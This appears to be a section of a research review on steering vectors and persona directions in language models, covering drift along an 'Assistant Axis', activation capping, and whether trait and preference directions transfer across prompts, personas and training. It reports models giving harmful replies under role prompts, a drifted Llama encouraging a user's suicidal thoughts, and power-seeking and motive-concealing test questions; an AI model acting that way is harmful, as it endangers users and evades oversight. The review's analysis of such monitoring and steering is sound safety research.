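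They conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before. The regressions support this less strongly than they appear to. The messages came from four very different subjects, so a summary that only identified the subject would predict much of the position. Consecutive messages in one conversation also tend to be alike, so the latest message can explain little about a change in position. Neither regression included the model's previous position as a predictor.

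One of their case studies is more direct evidence that the position can recover. A prompt told Qwen to play an information broker who arranges insider trades, and Qwen's projection started far from the Assistant. It moved further away when the user asked about the broker's background and moved back when the user asked for ordinary explanations. After enough explanations, it returned to the Assistant's range. Qwen then refused a request about fake passports in half of the runs, though it had consistently complied with earlier unethical requests.

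Testing how conversation history affects a model's answers requires asking the same question after different conversations. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ContextEcho*, using 57 real sessions in which people worked with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. They copied a session at a chosen point, asked an unrelated question in the copy, such as what the model's favourite programming language was, and then discarded the copy. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like an assistant).

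In one session of 9,643 agent steps, answers after the real work averaged 0.72 points lower than answers after filler. In one pair of answers, the model said it had no preference after the filler but chose Python after the real work. Of the 23 models that Ding and colleagues tested on this session, 17 scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real work. The latest message was identical in both conditions, so it can't be the only influence on the answers.

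Ding and colleagues' result qualifies the finding that coding keeps models near the Assistant, since Lu and colleagues measured replies to coding questions in short chats without tools. But Ding and colleagues scored answers, not activations, and they don't claim that any internal persona state changed. The gap they found was often present at the earliest point they measured and didn't grow steadily with session length. Shuffled and unrelated sessions had similar effects, so the cause may be any realistic working context rather than the gradual wearing away of a character.

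In three models with three simulated users, the models stayed near the Assistant for practical tasks and moved further away for personal and philosophical ones. This pattern could serve as the kind of advance rule that the sixth test for a disposition allows. But Lu and colleagues found it by looking at the data, and the sessions from *ContextEcho* suggest that the rule should also account for the preceding context.

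### Harmful replies and activation capping

To test whether distance from the Assistant predicts harm, Lu and colleagues ran a separate two-turn experiment. The first turn combined one of the 275 role prompts with one of ten unrelated questions. The second was one of 440 harmful questions, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. The model's position after the first turn correlated moderately with the rate of harmful replies in the second (r = 0.39 to 0.52), accounting for about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate.

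The model very rarely gave harmful replies when it was near the Assistant end. Further away, how often it gave them depended on the role. "Angel" and "demon" were similarly far from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. A low projection therefore indicates that the model has left its default character, but gives little information about which character has replaced it.

These correlations come from explicit role prompts, so they don't show how well gradual drift in a conversation predicts harm. The evidence that such drift predicts harm is a handful of cases. In one, Llama moved away from the Assistant persona as a simulated user in distress grew attached to it, and the model eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

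Activation capping limits this movement. It changes an activation $h$ only when its projection on the axis falls below a threshold $\tau$:

$$h' = h - a \cdot \min(\langle h, a\rangle - \tau,\, 0)$$

where $a$ now has length 1. Low projections rise to the threshold, so this is a floor, whereas Meek and colleagues' cap on reward hacking was a ceiling.

Lu and colleagues set the threshold at the 25th percentile of the projections in their role-playing data, which they say is roughly the Assistant's typical value. They applied it at eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On 1,100 prompts that use a persona to elicit harmful content, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary gives the reduction as roughly 50%. Both figures are probably slightly too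 high, because Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold using the same tests. When they replayed the case studies with the same user messages, the capped models responded more safely, for instance by suggesting that the distressed user also talk to other people.

Capping shows that a model's position on the axis affects its behaviour and isn't only a by-product of the conversation. It also fits Lu and colleagues' view that training only loosely tethers models to the Assistant, since a floor on that position would change little if models stayed close to their default without it.

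### Steadier scores from interpolation

Ma and colleagues use Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation to turn a neutral prompt's position between the two ends of a trait direction into a score. The judge scores only the answers at the two ends, so the neutral position comes from the model's activations alone.

They compared this method with two questionnaires and with a judge's scores for open-ended answers, using ten sets of prompts for each. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B when the questions changed, as means and standard deviations across the ten sets:

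| Trait | 50-item questionnaire | 120-item questionnaire | Judged answers | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 82.5 ± 6.4 | 87.5 ± 3.7 | 82.5 ± 1.1 | 83.6 ± 0.8 |
| Conscientiousness | 60.0 ± 7.2 | 72.9 ± 5.3 | 90.5 ± 2.5 | 87.6 ± 0.7 |
| Extraversion | 47.5 ± 10.5 | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 42.9 ± 2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 75.0 ± 5.9 | 88.5 ± 4.2 | 93.3 ± 0.7 | 93.4 ± 0.7 |
| Neuroticism | 45.0 ± 18.1 | 38.5 ± 9.0 | 28.8 ± 2.9 | 36.5 ± 0.8 |

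Averaged over the five traits, the standard deviation is 1.1 points for interpolation, 4.5 for judged answers, and 9.6 and 7.0 for the questionnaires. Interpolation also has the smallest standard deviation for every trait in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, but its advantage over judged answers is large for extraversion and almost zero for agreeableness.

Does a steadier score mean a steadier trait? Suppose a score responds to the model's true level with sensitivity $g$ and also contains some independent error. Then

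$$\sigma^2_{\text{score}} = g^2\,\sigma^2_{\text{level}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}$$

A standard deviation of 1.1 means that the level could have varied by up to 1.1 points if $g$ is 1, or by up to 11 points if $g$ is 0.1. An instrument that always returned 50 would have a standard deviation of 0 however much the level varied.

Some features of the method would reduce the measured variation regardless of how much the trait itself varied. The method averages activations over all the questions in a set before computing the fraction, so differences between questions partly cancel out. It also limits the fraction to between 0 and 1, so if two prompt sets put the neutral prompt at 1.05 and 1.20, both would be recorded as 1.

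The methods also weren't tested in quite the same way. In the second half of the experiment, Ma and colleagues added a line about playing a role to the questionnaires, which could affect the model's answers. For interpolation, they instead reworded the two prompts that define the ends of the scale. This tests whether the scale stays consistent when those prompts are reworded, but it doesn't put the neutral model in a new situation.

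The methods also give different levels for the same trait. Qwen's conscientiousness is 60 on one questionnaire and 88 by interpolation. Llama's neuroticism is 12 when the judge scores its answers and 32 by interpolation. If the methods measure the same thing, at most one figure for each trait can be right. Ma and colleagues claim only lower variation, not correct absolute values, and acknowledge that neutral behaviour may not lie on the line between the two extremes.

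The low variation is therefore good evidence that the measurement is less noisy, but weak evidence that the trait is steady. To test whether the trait is steady, someone could keep the direction and both ends of the scale fixed and place the neutral prompt at the end of a long philosophical conversation. The drift on the Assistant Axis suggests that at least some trait scores would change. Ma and colleagues say that their results may not hold in long conversations or for agents with tools.

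### Levels within one reasoning trace

A model's trait level can change within a single reply. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) projected activations onto eight directions at every token while four models worked through multiple-choice questions. Each direction corresponded to a "reasoning persona", such as an interpreter who parses the problem, a monitor who tracks progress or an arbiter who commits to an answer.

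On average, the interpreter was strongest at the start and the arbiter at the end, with the explorer and solver active in between. This order is sensible, but the projections matched the text only weakly. Herrmann and colleagues had a language model label each paragraph with one persona, then checked how highly the projections ranked that persona. The projections did better than random ranking in all four models, though only barely in Qwen2.5-14B. They did better than a fixed ranking of personas by label frequency in only two models.

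The directions may be part of the problem. For models that reason before answering, Herrmann and colleagues extracted the directions from the final answers, then applied them to the reasoning. A direction that captures planning in a final answer may not capture it in the reasoning. The eight directions also overlapped so heavily that they were equivalent to only two to four independent ones.

Features of the projections over time predicted whether the final answer was correct, but projections onto random vectors did about as well, so the predictive signal can't be credited to the personas. Steering according to the most predictive features raised accuracy slightly in three models, for example from 62.3% to 64.5% in a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, but lowered it from 53.0% to 38.5% in Phi-4-reasoning. Each test used 504 questions and had no significance estimates, so the small gains could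 be due to chance.

None of the eight personas is a goal-pursuit trait. The arbiter is the closest, because it involves settling on an answer, which is when a satisficer would stop. In one example, steering towards the arbiter in the fourth paragraph made the DeepSeek model commit to a solution and end its reasoning there. If a direction for persistence behaved like the persona directions, averaging it over the whole reply would hide the point where the model settles on an answer.

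Reasoning can also change the result of a behavioural test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) measured how far harmful fine-tuning had shifted Qwen3.5-9B on questions about self-interest. In the version with 75% harmful training, the shift was 21 percentage points when the model answered at once and 5 points after 256 tokens of reasoning. The weights were the same in both conditions, so a single figure for the model's self-interest would be misleading without stating the amount of reasoning.

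### Goal pursuit as part of a character

When a model drifts along the Assistant Axis, the character it is playing changes. A level of ambition or persistence measured in the default setting may therefore belong to the Assistant character and not to the model in general. For instance, the high agentic scores in Zeng and colleagues' audit come from single answers, with no conversation that could have moved the model to another character.

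Even the direction of the change is hard to predict. "Zealot" and "procrastinator" were both among the five roles least similar to Llama's default activation. A model that leaves the Assistant persona could therefore pursue its task much harder or barely at all, just as it could take on the role of "angel" or "demon".

There is also a geometric complication. If $\theta$ is the angle between the Assistant Axis and a persistence direction, a drop of $\delta$ along the axis lowers the persistence projection by $\delta\cos\theta$, even if nothing else in the activation changes. With a cosine of 0.5, a drop of 6 lowers the projection by 3. The character might really have become less persistent, or the two directions might merely overlap. (Whether the same direction still represents persistence in another persona is a further question.)

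*Many Are My Names* (2026) corrects for a similar overlap in an experiment on sparse autoencoder features. It measures how far random features move a model along an axis between the Assistant and other personas, and fits a line that predicts this movement from each feature's cosine with the axis. It counts only movement beyond that prediction as a real effect. Studies of persistence could adapt this correction, then steer the drifted model to check that the direction still affects how long the model keeps trying.

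A short search of arXiv in October 2026 found no study that follows a model's projection on a goal-pursuit direction through a long agent task. In the closest work, studies of cheating use emotion and task-badness directions, which track the model's situation rather than goal pursuit. *REVEAL* (2026) describes two other projects. One derives directions from successful and failed agent runs, but a direction for success may reflect how easy the task was as much as how hard the agent tried. The other steers agents along axes of behavioural drift at the points where they move from reasoning to action.

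*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measures a trait level as an agent acts, though only at one step, just before the agent writes the most important setting in a tool call. It projects the change in activations caused by the agent's stored memories onto a direction for a behavioural bias. Biased memories moved the activations much further along this direction than neutral ones did, so an agent that keeps notes could carry a shift from one task into the next.

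Researchers could test persistence without disturbing a long task by using Ding and colleagues' method of copying a session and discarding the copy. At early and late steps, they could present the copy with the same failed attempt, or the same news that the target has been met, and record its projections on persistence and the Assistant Axis. A satisficer's persistence should fall whenever it has met its target. If drift caused the drop, persistence should be lower at the late steps even when the target has not been met.

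## Whether the same direction holds across prompts, tasks and personas

A change in the measured trait level is informative only if the direction still tracks the trait in the new setting. Researchers have checked this across new questions, prompts, tasks and personas, either by steering with the original direction or by extracting the direction again there, but rarely for goal-pursuit traits.

### Questions that move the wrong way

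Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, ran an early and broad test. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, including sets on power-seeking, wealth-seeking, survival instinct and willingness to use social engineering to achieve goals. Each question has one answer that matches the trait and one that doesn't. Tan and colleagues appended each answer to the question in turn and subtracted the activations at the answer token. The average of these differences over a set is the trait direction. They did this in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, and measured the trait as

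$$m = \text{logit}(y^+) - \text{logit}(y^-)$$

where $y^+$ is the matching answer, $y^-$ is the other answer, and a logit is the raw score the model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. They steered with seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the results. The slope of the line, which they call steerability, is the change in $m$ per unit of steering.

The average slope can be positive even when steering fails on many questions. If $m$ rises from −3 to 3 on one question as the coefficient goes from −1.5 to 1.5, and falls from 1.5 to −1.5 on another, the slopes are 2 and −1. Their average is 0.5, although steering moves the model away from the trait on one of the two questions. In several of the 40 sets, steering moved the model away from the trait on almost half of the questions. The slopes tended to cluster around one value in sets where steering worked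 well on average, and more often formed two clusters where it worked badly, as they did for myopia.

The answer format caused part of the problem. Tan and colleagues had randomized which letter stood for the matching answer, but some directions still worked better when the matching answer was "A" and others when it was "B". Directions showed similar differences between "Yes" and "No". These differences explained much of the variation between questions in some sets but left most of it unexplained in others.

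The content of the answers may also affect whether a direction holds across questions. In one power-seeking question, a healthcare team invites the model to advise on life-and-death decisions. The answer that counts as power-seeking accepts the role because the influence would let the model provide fair care, while the other answer asks for a lesser advisory role. A direction built from such questions could capture eagerness to help as well as desire for power, and on some other questions the two traits will favor different answers.

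These are old models, and at least one of the traits seems easier to steer in a newer one. Pham and colleagues raised the average probability of myopic answers in Gemma-2-9B-IT from 0.24 to 0.82. The probability must have fallen on fewer than half of the questions, since otherwise the average could have reached 0.74 at most.

### New instructions in the prompt

Tan and colleagues also tested whether directions still work when the prompt changes. For power-seeking, they added a sentence telling the model that it wanted more power and influence, or that it didn't, and steered the model with a direction extracted under a different prompt. Two of the four tests used a direction from a neutral prompt. The other two used a direction from a system prompt that encouraged or discouraged the trait, and the user's message in the new setting did the opposite.

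Directions that worked in the original setting mostly worked in the new one. Across the 40 sets, the rank correlation between steerability in the two settings was 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. The sets therefore roughly kept their order, but rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the effects and would be just as high if every effect had halved. Steering was weaker on average in the new setting, especially in Qwen, and it transferred poorly for several traits.

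Tan and colleagues then compared the vectors they had extracted under different prompts. The more the model's unsteered answers differed between two prompts, the less similar the vectors were (rank correlations of −0.63 in Llama and −0.86 in Qwen). In these data, a prompt that changes the trait level therefore tends to rotate the direction as well, so projections on the old direction may be least reliable when the level has changed most. Steering was less affected, as the difference in unsteered answers was only weakly related to how well a vector from one prompt steered the model under another, compared with a vector extracted under that second prompt (−0.26 and −0.46).

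The linear representation hypothesis is that one direction represents a concept everywhere, and only tests in new settings can support it. Almost any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough region, so a direction that works on prompts like those it came from could reflect a pattern that holds only near those prompts.

### Two signs that a direction will be unreliable

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun looked for properties of the activations that predict these failures. Braun again steered Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 36 question sets of the same kind on behaviours including power-seeking. One question from the social engineering set asks whether the model would disclose its true motives even if doing so made its goals harder to achieve. Answering "No" counts as showing the trait.

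The first property is directional agreement. Each question $i$ gives its own difference $\Delta_i$ between the activations for the matching and non-matching answers, and the steering vector $s$ is the average of these differences. Directional agreement is the average cosine between the two:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\Delta_i \cdot s}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert \, \lVert s \rVert}$$

Suppose two questions have differences of (4,1) and (−2,1). The steering vector is their mean, (1,1), and its cosines with the two differences are 0.86 and −0.32. If the model's answer to each question depends on its position along that question's own difference, adding the vector moves the model towards the matching answer on the first question but slightly away from it on the second. This is one way steering could work backwards on some questions.

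The second property is separability, or how little the two groups of activations overlap along the steering direction. If their averages are 4 units apart and the standard deviation within each group is 1, they barely overlap. If the standard deviation is 4, they overlap heavily, even though the averages and the steering vector are unchanged.

Braun found that both properties predict how reliably a vector steers. This seems to contradict the near-zero correlation that Bas and Novak report, but their measure of separation may not have accounted for the spread within each group, as Braun's does.

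Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. Tan and colleagues mention another possibility, that a set of questions mixes several behaviours the model represents separately. "Persistence" could easily be such a mixture, since it includes rerunning a failed command, looking for another method and arguing with a user who has said no. A separate direction might represent each of these well, but the average of those directions would still score badly on both of Braun's measures.

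Braun also extracted vectors using seven prompt formats. The vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions but steered about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same question sets. A low cosine similarity between two vectors is therefore poor evidence that one will fail in the other's setting.

### From short questions to writing tasks

The tests so far change the wording around a multiple-choice question, whereas Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) changed the task in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*. They extracted 36 vectors for writing styles, such as formal tone, bullet points and rhyme, from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. They followed the persona vectors procedure, using short questions such as what makes a good cup of coffee. For each style, they chose the layer and coefficient that scored highest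 while keeping the text coherent, then used the same settings when the models summarized documents and wrote emails.

Many styles were much weaker in the new tasks, and more of them degraded in summaries than in emails. Second-person narration and the use of headers and sub-headers transferred badly in both models. Subbiah and colleagues chart the losses for each style but give no average. They suggest that injecting a style is less natural in a summary, which is usually impersonal, and that a vector may capture aspects of a trait that are specific to the task it came from.

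Some of the apparent loss probably comes from the design. One judge model scored the short answers from 0 to 100, and another scored the summaries and emails from −2 to 2, so a difference between judges could look like a failure to transfer. Subbiah and colleagues had also tuned the settings on the short questions, five at a time, and the best of many settings on a small sample will usually do worse elsewhere. The tweet style shows the reverse effect. It was among the ten least effective styles on the short questions in both models, so it had little room to fall, and its score rose considerably in the new tasks.

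Even so, a goal-pursuit direction is harder to transfer than any of these. The styles are visible in almost any text, and both tasks still consist of producing one piece of writing. Showing persistence means something different when the direction is moved from written answers to an agent with tools, because the agent has to make another attempt, not just describe one.

Subbiah and colleagues also tested whether vectors keep their effects when combined. Adding two at once reduced the average expression of the two styles by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and the method. With four, most methods produced no net expression of the requested styles. An agent's conduct depends on several traits, such as ambition, persistence and respect for rules, so testing a direction alone may not show what happens when the other traits also change.

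Zeng and colleagues report a more encouraging result for pairs of traits. They found destructive interference only when both traits were steerable, and not when either was a natural trait, a category that includes all nine of their agentic traits. But steering barely raises natural traits, so a second vector may have had little effect to disrupt.

### Extracting a trait again under each persona

A persona can change how a model behaves in every task. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) tests whether it also changes the trait direction. Researchers usually extract a direction from the default Assistant. In this study, they repeated the extraction with prompts that had the model play other characters, which gave a separate direction for each combination of trait and persona.

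The subtraction behind each vector removes anything that a persona adds equally to the activations with and without the trait. If playing a pirate shifted every activation by the same amount, the vector for assertiveness would be the same for the pirate as for the Assistant. A different vector therefore means that the persona and the trait interact. The study found that the model encoded traits such as assertiveness differently under different personas, and that the differences were consistent across traits and personas. Where the vectors differed, steering also had different effects on behaviour, and probes differed in how well they worked. The study suggests that both tools may work less well as a model moves away from the Assistant.

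If this result is right, a model's drift away from the Assistant persona in a long conversation changes both the measured level of a trait and what that measurement means.

An assertive pirate and an assertive nurse write different things, so some of the difference between their vectors could come from the content of the text, even if the model uses one representation of assertiveness for both. Two extractions from the same persona would also differ a little by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the vectors, steering and probes agree, but that agreement doesn't separate the trait from the way each character expresses it.

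### One preference direction under six personas

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) took a single direction from the Assistant and kept it fixed while changing the persona. The direction represents how much the model favours a task, and they derived it from the model's choices instead of from answers it was instructed to give.

They gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, including everyday requests, maths problems and harmful requests, and had the model choose which one to complete. From the choices they estimated a utility for each task, a number that is higher for tasks that win more of their comparisons. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utility from the activation $x$ at the end of the task prompt:

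$$\hat{\mu} = w \cdot x + b$$

The weights $w$ are the preference direction. For new tasks, the predicted utilities correlated with the model's actual utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

A probe could predict which tasks a model prefers by recognizing their subjects, if the model likes some subjects more than others. To rule this out, Gilg and colleagues kept the tasks fixed and changed what the model was supposed to like. They gave it a ten-sentence biography and altered only the sentence about one interest. They compared each task's probe score under a biography that expressed the interest with its score under one that expressed dislike. The task that matched the interest had the largest gain of the 50 tasks in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen.

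The evil persona reversed the gap between harmful and harmless tasks, but only in Gemma and only after a completed response. With the Assistant persona, completed harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower on Gemma's preference direction than harmless tasks on the same subjects. With a prompt to play a man who enjoys cruelty, they scored 1.15 higher. A probe built on a separate text-embedding model, which had access to the words but not to Gemma's activations, still scored the harmful tasks lower. In the other conditions, including all those with Qwen, the gap narrowed without reversing.

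Gilg and colleagues used six personas with very different preferences in the steering experiment: the evil character, a mathematician, a contrarian, an AI called Aura that believes it has subjective experience, a strategist and a slacker. The last two have preferences close to goal-pursuit traits. The strategist wants influence and control and despises servile work, while the slacker picks whatever takes the least effort.

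Gilg and colleagues added the Assistant's preference direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. As the coefficient went from −0.06 to 0.06 times the typical activation size, the probability that Gemma chose the steered task rose from about 0.05 to about 0.95, averaged over the six personas. The rise was at least 0.81 for every persona. Steering only one of the tasks had roughly half the effect. In the Assistant, a random direction of the same size had no effect. They chose the range of coefficients after seeing the results, so the exact endpoints are less meaningful, but that choice hardly explains an effect this large.

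The evil character chose the harmless task when the vector was added to that task. This suggests that the direction does more than make a model follow its persona prompt more closely. If that were all it did, steering should have pushed the character towards the harmful task wherever the vector was added.

The possibility that the vector simply marks a task as the one to pick is harder to rule out. Such a marker would work under any persona without representing how much the persona values the task, and Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence doesn't exclude every explanation based on salience. The biography results suggest that this isn't the full explanation, because the scores followed the model's preferences even without steering. But the direction also separates true statements from false ones, so it may represent approval in general, not just a liking for tasks.

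The direction is also better at controlling choices than at predicting them, and its success depends on the model:

| Test of the Assistant's preference direction | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steering choices without a persona | Gemma | probability from about 0.01 to 0.99 |
| Steering choices under six prompted personas | Gemma | probability from about 0.05 to 0.95 |
| Steering choices | Qwen | no comparable effect |
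| Predicting the evil persona's utilities | Gemma | r = 0.24 |
| Predicting the utilities of a model fine-tuned as a sadist | Qwen | r = −0.10 |

The probe's correlation of 0.24 with the evil persona's utilities is more impressive than it looks, because those utilities correlate with the Assistant's at −0.15. A probe that tracked only the Assistant's preferences would have produced a negative correlation. But 0.24 still accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's preferences, which is far too little for the probe to serve as a monitor.

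Probes also remained strongly biased towards the persona they were trained on. Gilg and colleagues trained probes on each of the six personas and applied them to the activations of the other five. On average, the predictions correlated at 0.67 with the preferences of the persona the probe was trained on, and at only 0.43 with those of the persona the model was playing. The slacker's probe was the best at predicting its own persona's preferences and the worst at predicting those of the others, perhaps because the effort a task requires is easy to read from the prompt but matters less to the other personas.

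The two results with Qwen leave open whether the finding generalizes. Qwen is the larger model, and Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may compress different personas' preferences into a shared space, while a larger one can keep them apart. The steering method may also suit Qwen's architecture less well. A probe can still work after further training, as one from the standard Llama-3.1-8B predicted the preferences of 11 versions fine-tuned to have different characters better than the Assistant's own preferences did. The wording of the claim has also become more cautious, from "largely shared across personas" in the conference abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* to a statement in the longer version that some preference information transfers.

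### Whether the two results conflict

One study finds that trait directions depend on the persona, while Gilg and colleagues find a preference direction that works under six personas. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences between the tests. The first study extracts a new vector for every persona and compares them. When Gilg and colleagues did the same for preference, their vectors also differed, with an average cosine of 0.09 between personas and a maximum of 0.31, though such cosines can mislead. Their cross-persona result comes from a different test, in which they steered every persona with the Assistant's vector.

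The two studies also deal with different kinds of property. Assertiveness is a way of behaving, and what it consists of may depend on who is being assertive. Preference is closer to a quantity that any character needs in order to choose. Suppose that persona $p$ assigns a value $u_p(i)$ to task $i$, and that the model turns values into choices by a rule $F$ that is the same for every persona:

$$P_p(\text{choose } A) = F\big(u_p(A) - u_p(B)\big)$$

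Let $A$ be a friendly email and $B$ a threatening one. The Assistant values them at 2 and −3, and the evil character values them at −1 and 1. $A$'s value minus $B$'s is therefore 5 for the Assistant, which chooses the friendly email, and −2 for the evil character, which chooses the threatening one. Steering that adds 3 to the value of $A$ and subtracts 3 from the value of $B$ raises these differences to 11 and 4, so the evil character now chooses the friendly email too. The same steering works on both because they share $F$, although $u_p$ is different for each.

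On this account, the goals change but the mechanism for valuing options is stable. This fits what happened when Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma without offering it a choice. Pushing the activations up along the preference direction seemed to make the evil character more evil and the contrarian more contrarian. In the Assistant, it didn't measurably increase evil behaviour, but the model became more assertive about its preferences and turned down work as beneath it. The direction appears to strengthen the active persona's preferences, whatever they are.

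The results would conflict only if the same kind of property behaved differently in the same test. If the Assistant's assertiveness vector had no effect under personas where the preference vector works well, then directions for traits would be less stable than those for preference. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the effects of steering differ between personas. This is a weaker finding, because a vector can affect a pirate and a nurse differently and still make both more assertive.

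The distinction matters for goal pursuit because "ambition" could refer to either part. The strategist's desire for control concerns which tasks it values, so it belongs to $u_p$ and can disappear when the prompt is removed. How long a character keeps trying for something it values could depend on a shared mechanism, as its choices seem to. Nobody appears to have tested this. An experimenter could extract a persistence direction from the Assistant, steer the strategist and the slacker with it, and count their attempts after repeated failures. If the direction is shared, both should make more attempts than they do without steering, even if the slacker still gives up first.

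In the preference results, with the number of training tasks fixed at 2,000, a probe trained on four personas predicted the preferences of a new one much better than a probe trained on one (average r of 0.71 against 0.49). A persistence direction extracted from several personas might likewise track persistence in new ones better than a direction extracted only from the Assistant. Prompting personas in advance may not be enough, though. Lu and colleagues point out that multi-turn conversations could bring out personas that their role prompts did not, and those are the ones that matter if a model drifts.

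### Consistency within a type of situation

Personality psychologists found that people behave much less consistently across situations than early trait theories assumed. Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed that the stable part of a personality is a pattern of responses to situations. For example, someone may be reliably talkative with friends but quiet at work. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Personas*, looked for this kind of pattern inside Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

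One study examined individual neurons in transformers' feed-forward layers rather than directions in the residual stream. The researchers sorted personality questions into 30 topics and had the models answer under prompts for the high and low ends of each Big Five trait. They counted a neuron as a persona neuron for a topic if its activation rate differed by more than ten percentage points between the two prompts.

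The activity of these neurons varied considerably from topic to topic. After Wei and colleagues reduced the data to its main components, the two most distant topics for one trait were about as far apart as different traits were. Similar topics lay close together. Individual questions from four topics formed distinct clusters by topic, with some overlap between related topics. They conclude that a model's personality depends on the situation but is consistent within each situation.

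This is weaker evidence about traits than it seems, because the comparison uses how often the selected neurons were active, not how much the personality prompts changed their activity. A neuron that responds to both cooking and friendliness will be more active in questions about cooking, whatever the personality. Similar topics could therefore be close together because of their subject matter. The clusters also come partly from the method, linear discriminant analysis, which looks for the axes that best separate groups the researcher has already labelled.

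A steering test avoids some of these problems. For each new question, Wei and colleagues found the topics with the most similar neuron activity and gave the persona neurons for those topics more weight. On an existing personality benchmark, this method averaged 9.59 out of 10, compared with 9.43 for an earlier method that steers neurons the same way for every topic. The variance of the scores was 0.30, compared with 0.49 for the earlier method. On a new benchmark that covers all 30 topics, the new method averaged 9.26 with a variance of 0.58, and the earlier one averaged 9.09 with a variance of 0.66. Taking the situation into account seems to help, but the earlier method does nearly as well without it. For conscientiousness, the Big Five trait closest to persistence, the new method scored slightly lower than the earlier one on the first benchmark and slightly higher on the second.

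Neurons that change with the topic are also compatible with a direction that doesn't. Leaving out the gating found in recent models, a feed-forward layer adds the following to the residual stream:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i \text{act}(x \cdot w_i)\, u_i$$

where $w_i$ determines what neuron $i$ responds to and $u_i$ is the vector it writes. Suppose that persistence in coding activates two neurons that write (2,0) and (1,1), and persistence in negotiation activates two others that write (3,0) and (0,1). The two situations have no neurons in common, but the total is (3,1) in both, so a researcher who extracted the trait from the residual stream would find the same direction.

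## What training does to trait directions

Zeng and colleagues leave open whether their map of trait directions still holds after fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data. Training changes the weights that turn text into activations, while a new prompt or persona changes only the input text. Training could therefore move the directions themselves as well as the model's position along them.

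### Directions that form early in pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published many intermediate versions, called checkpoints. They used 17 checkpoints, mostly from early in the run, ranging from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens of training text.

The standard extraction relies on instructions, which a model doesn't follow reliably during pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues instead had the model continue a text that described a character called Alex and began a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbour's wallet full of cash. The descriptions came in contrasting pairs, such as one where Alex wants to cause harm and one where he wants to help. After the usual filtering and subtraction, they steered the model on neutral situations and recorded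 the steering effect, which is the rise in the judge's score for the trait.

Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining (roughly 13 billion tokens). They may exist earlier, but the method only works once a model can write coherent sentences. Steering for evil was close to its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while steering for humour still barely worked at the end of pretraining. At the same strength, random vectors and vectors built from the same continuations with shuffled labels had almost no effect.

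The directions kept changing after they appeared. The earliest had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the directions at the end of pretraining. That is well above chance, since random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions have cosines near 0, but each unit of steering along an early direction moves the model only about 0.3 units along the final one. The early vectors still steered the finished assistant, although later ones generally did so more strongly.

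Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that the same direction persists throughout training. A more cautious reading is that several directions can produce the same trait and that an early one still works later. Their results with three vectors for evil, extracted separately from descriptions, dialogues and stories, support this reading. The vectors had cosines below 0.5 with one another, yet they mostly worked in the formats the others came from.

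### The effect of post-training

Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, had three stages in OLMo-3. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trained it to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. Finally, reinforcement learning trained it on tasks whose answers a program can check. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered the model after each stage with vectors from pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the steering effect only for impoliteness. DPO reduced the effects for evil and sycophancy, and reinforcement learning reduced them only slightly further.

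Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe this as post-training changing the strength of a trait that pretraining created. However, the steering effect doesn't measure how strong a trait is without steering. Suppose a model's sycophancy score is 20 without steering and 60 with it, and DPO raises the unsteered score to 35 but leaves the steered score at 60. The steering effect has dropped from 40 to 25, even though the unsteered model has become more sycophantic. A drop could also mean that the old vector fits the new model less well. Comparing unsteered scores or projections before and after DPO would show whether the trait level fell.

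The findings broadly held in a second model, Apertus-8B, whose earliest available checkpoint came 1.4% of the way through pretraining. Post-training weakened steering less than in OLMo-3, except for the evil trait. Evil vectors taken from checkpoints before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant. An early direction can therefore stop being useful, at least at the steering strengths tested.

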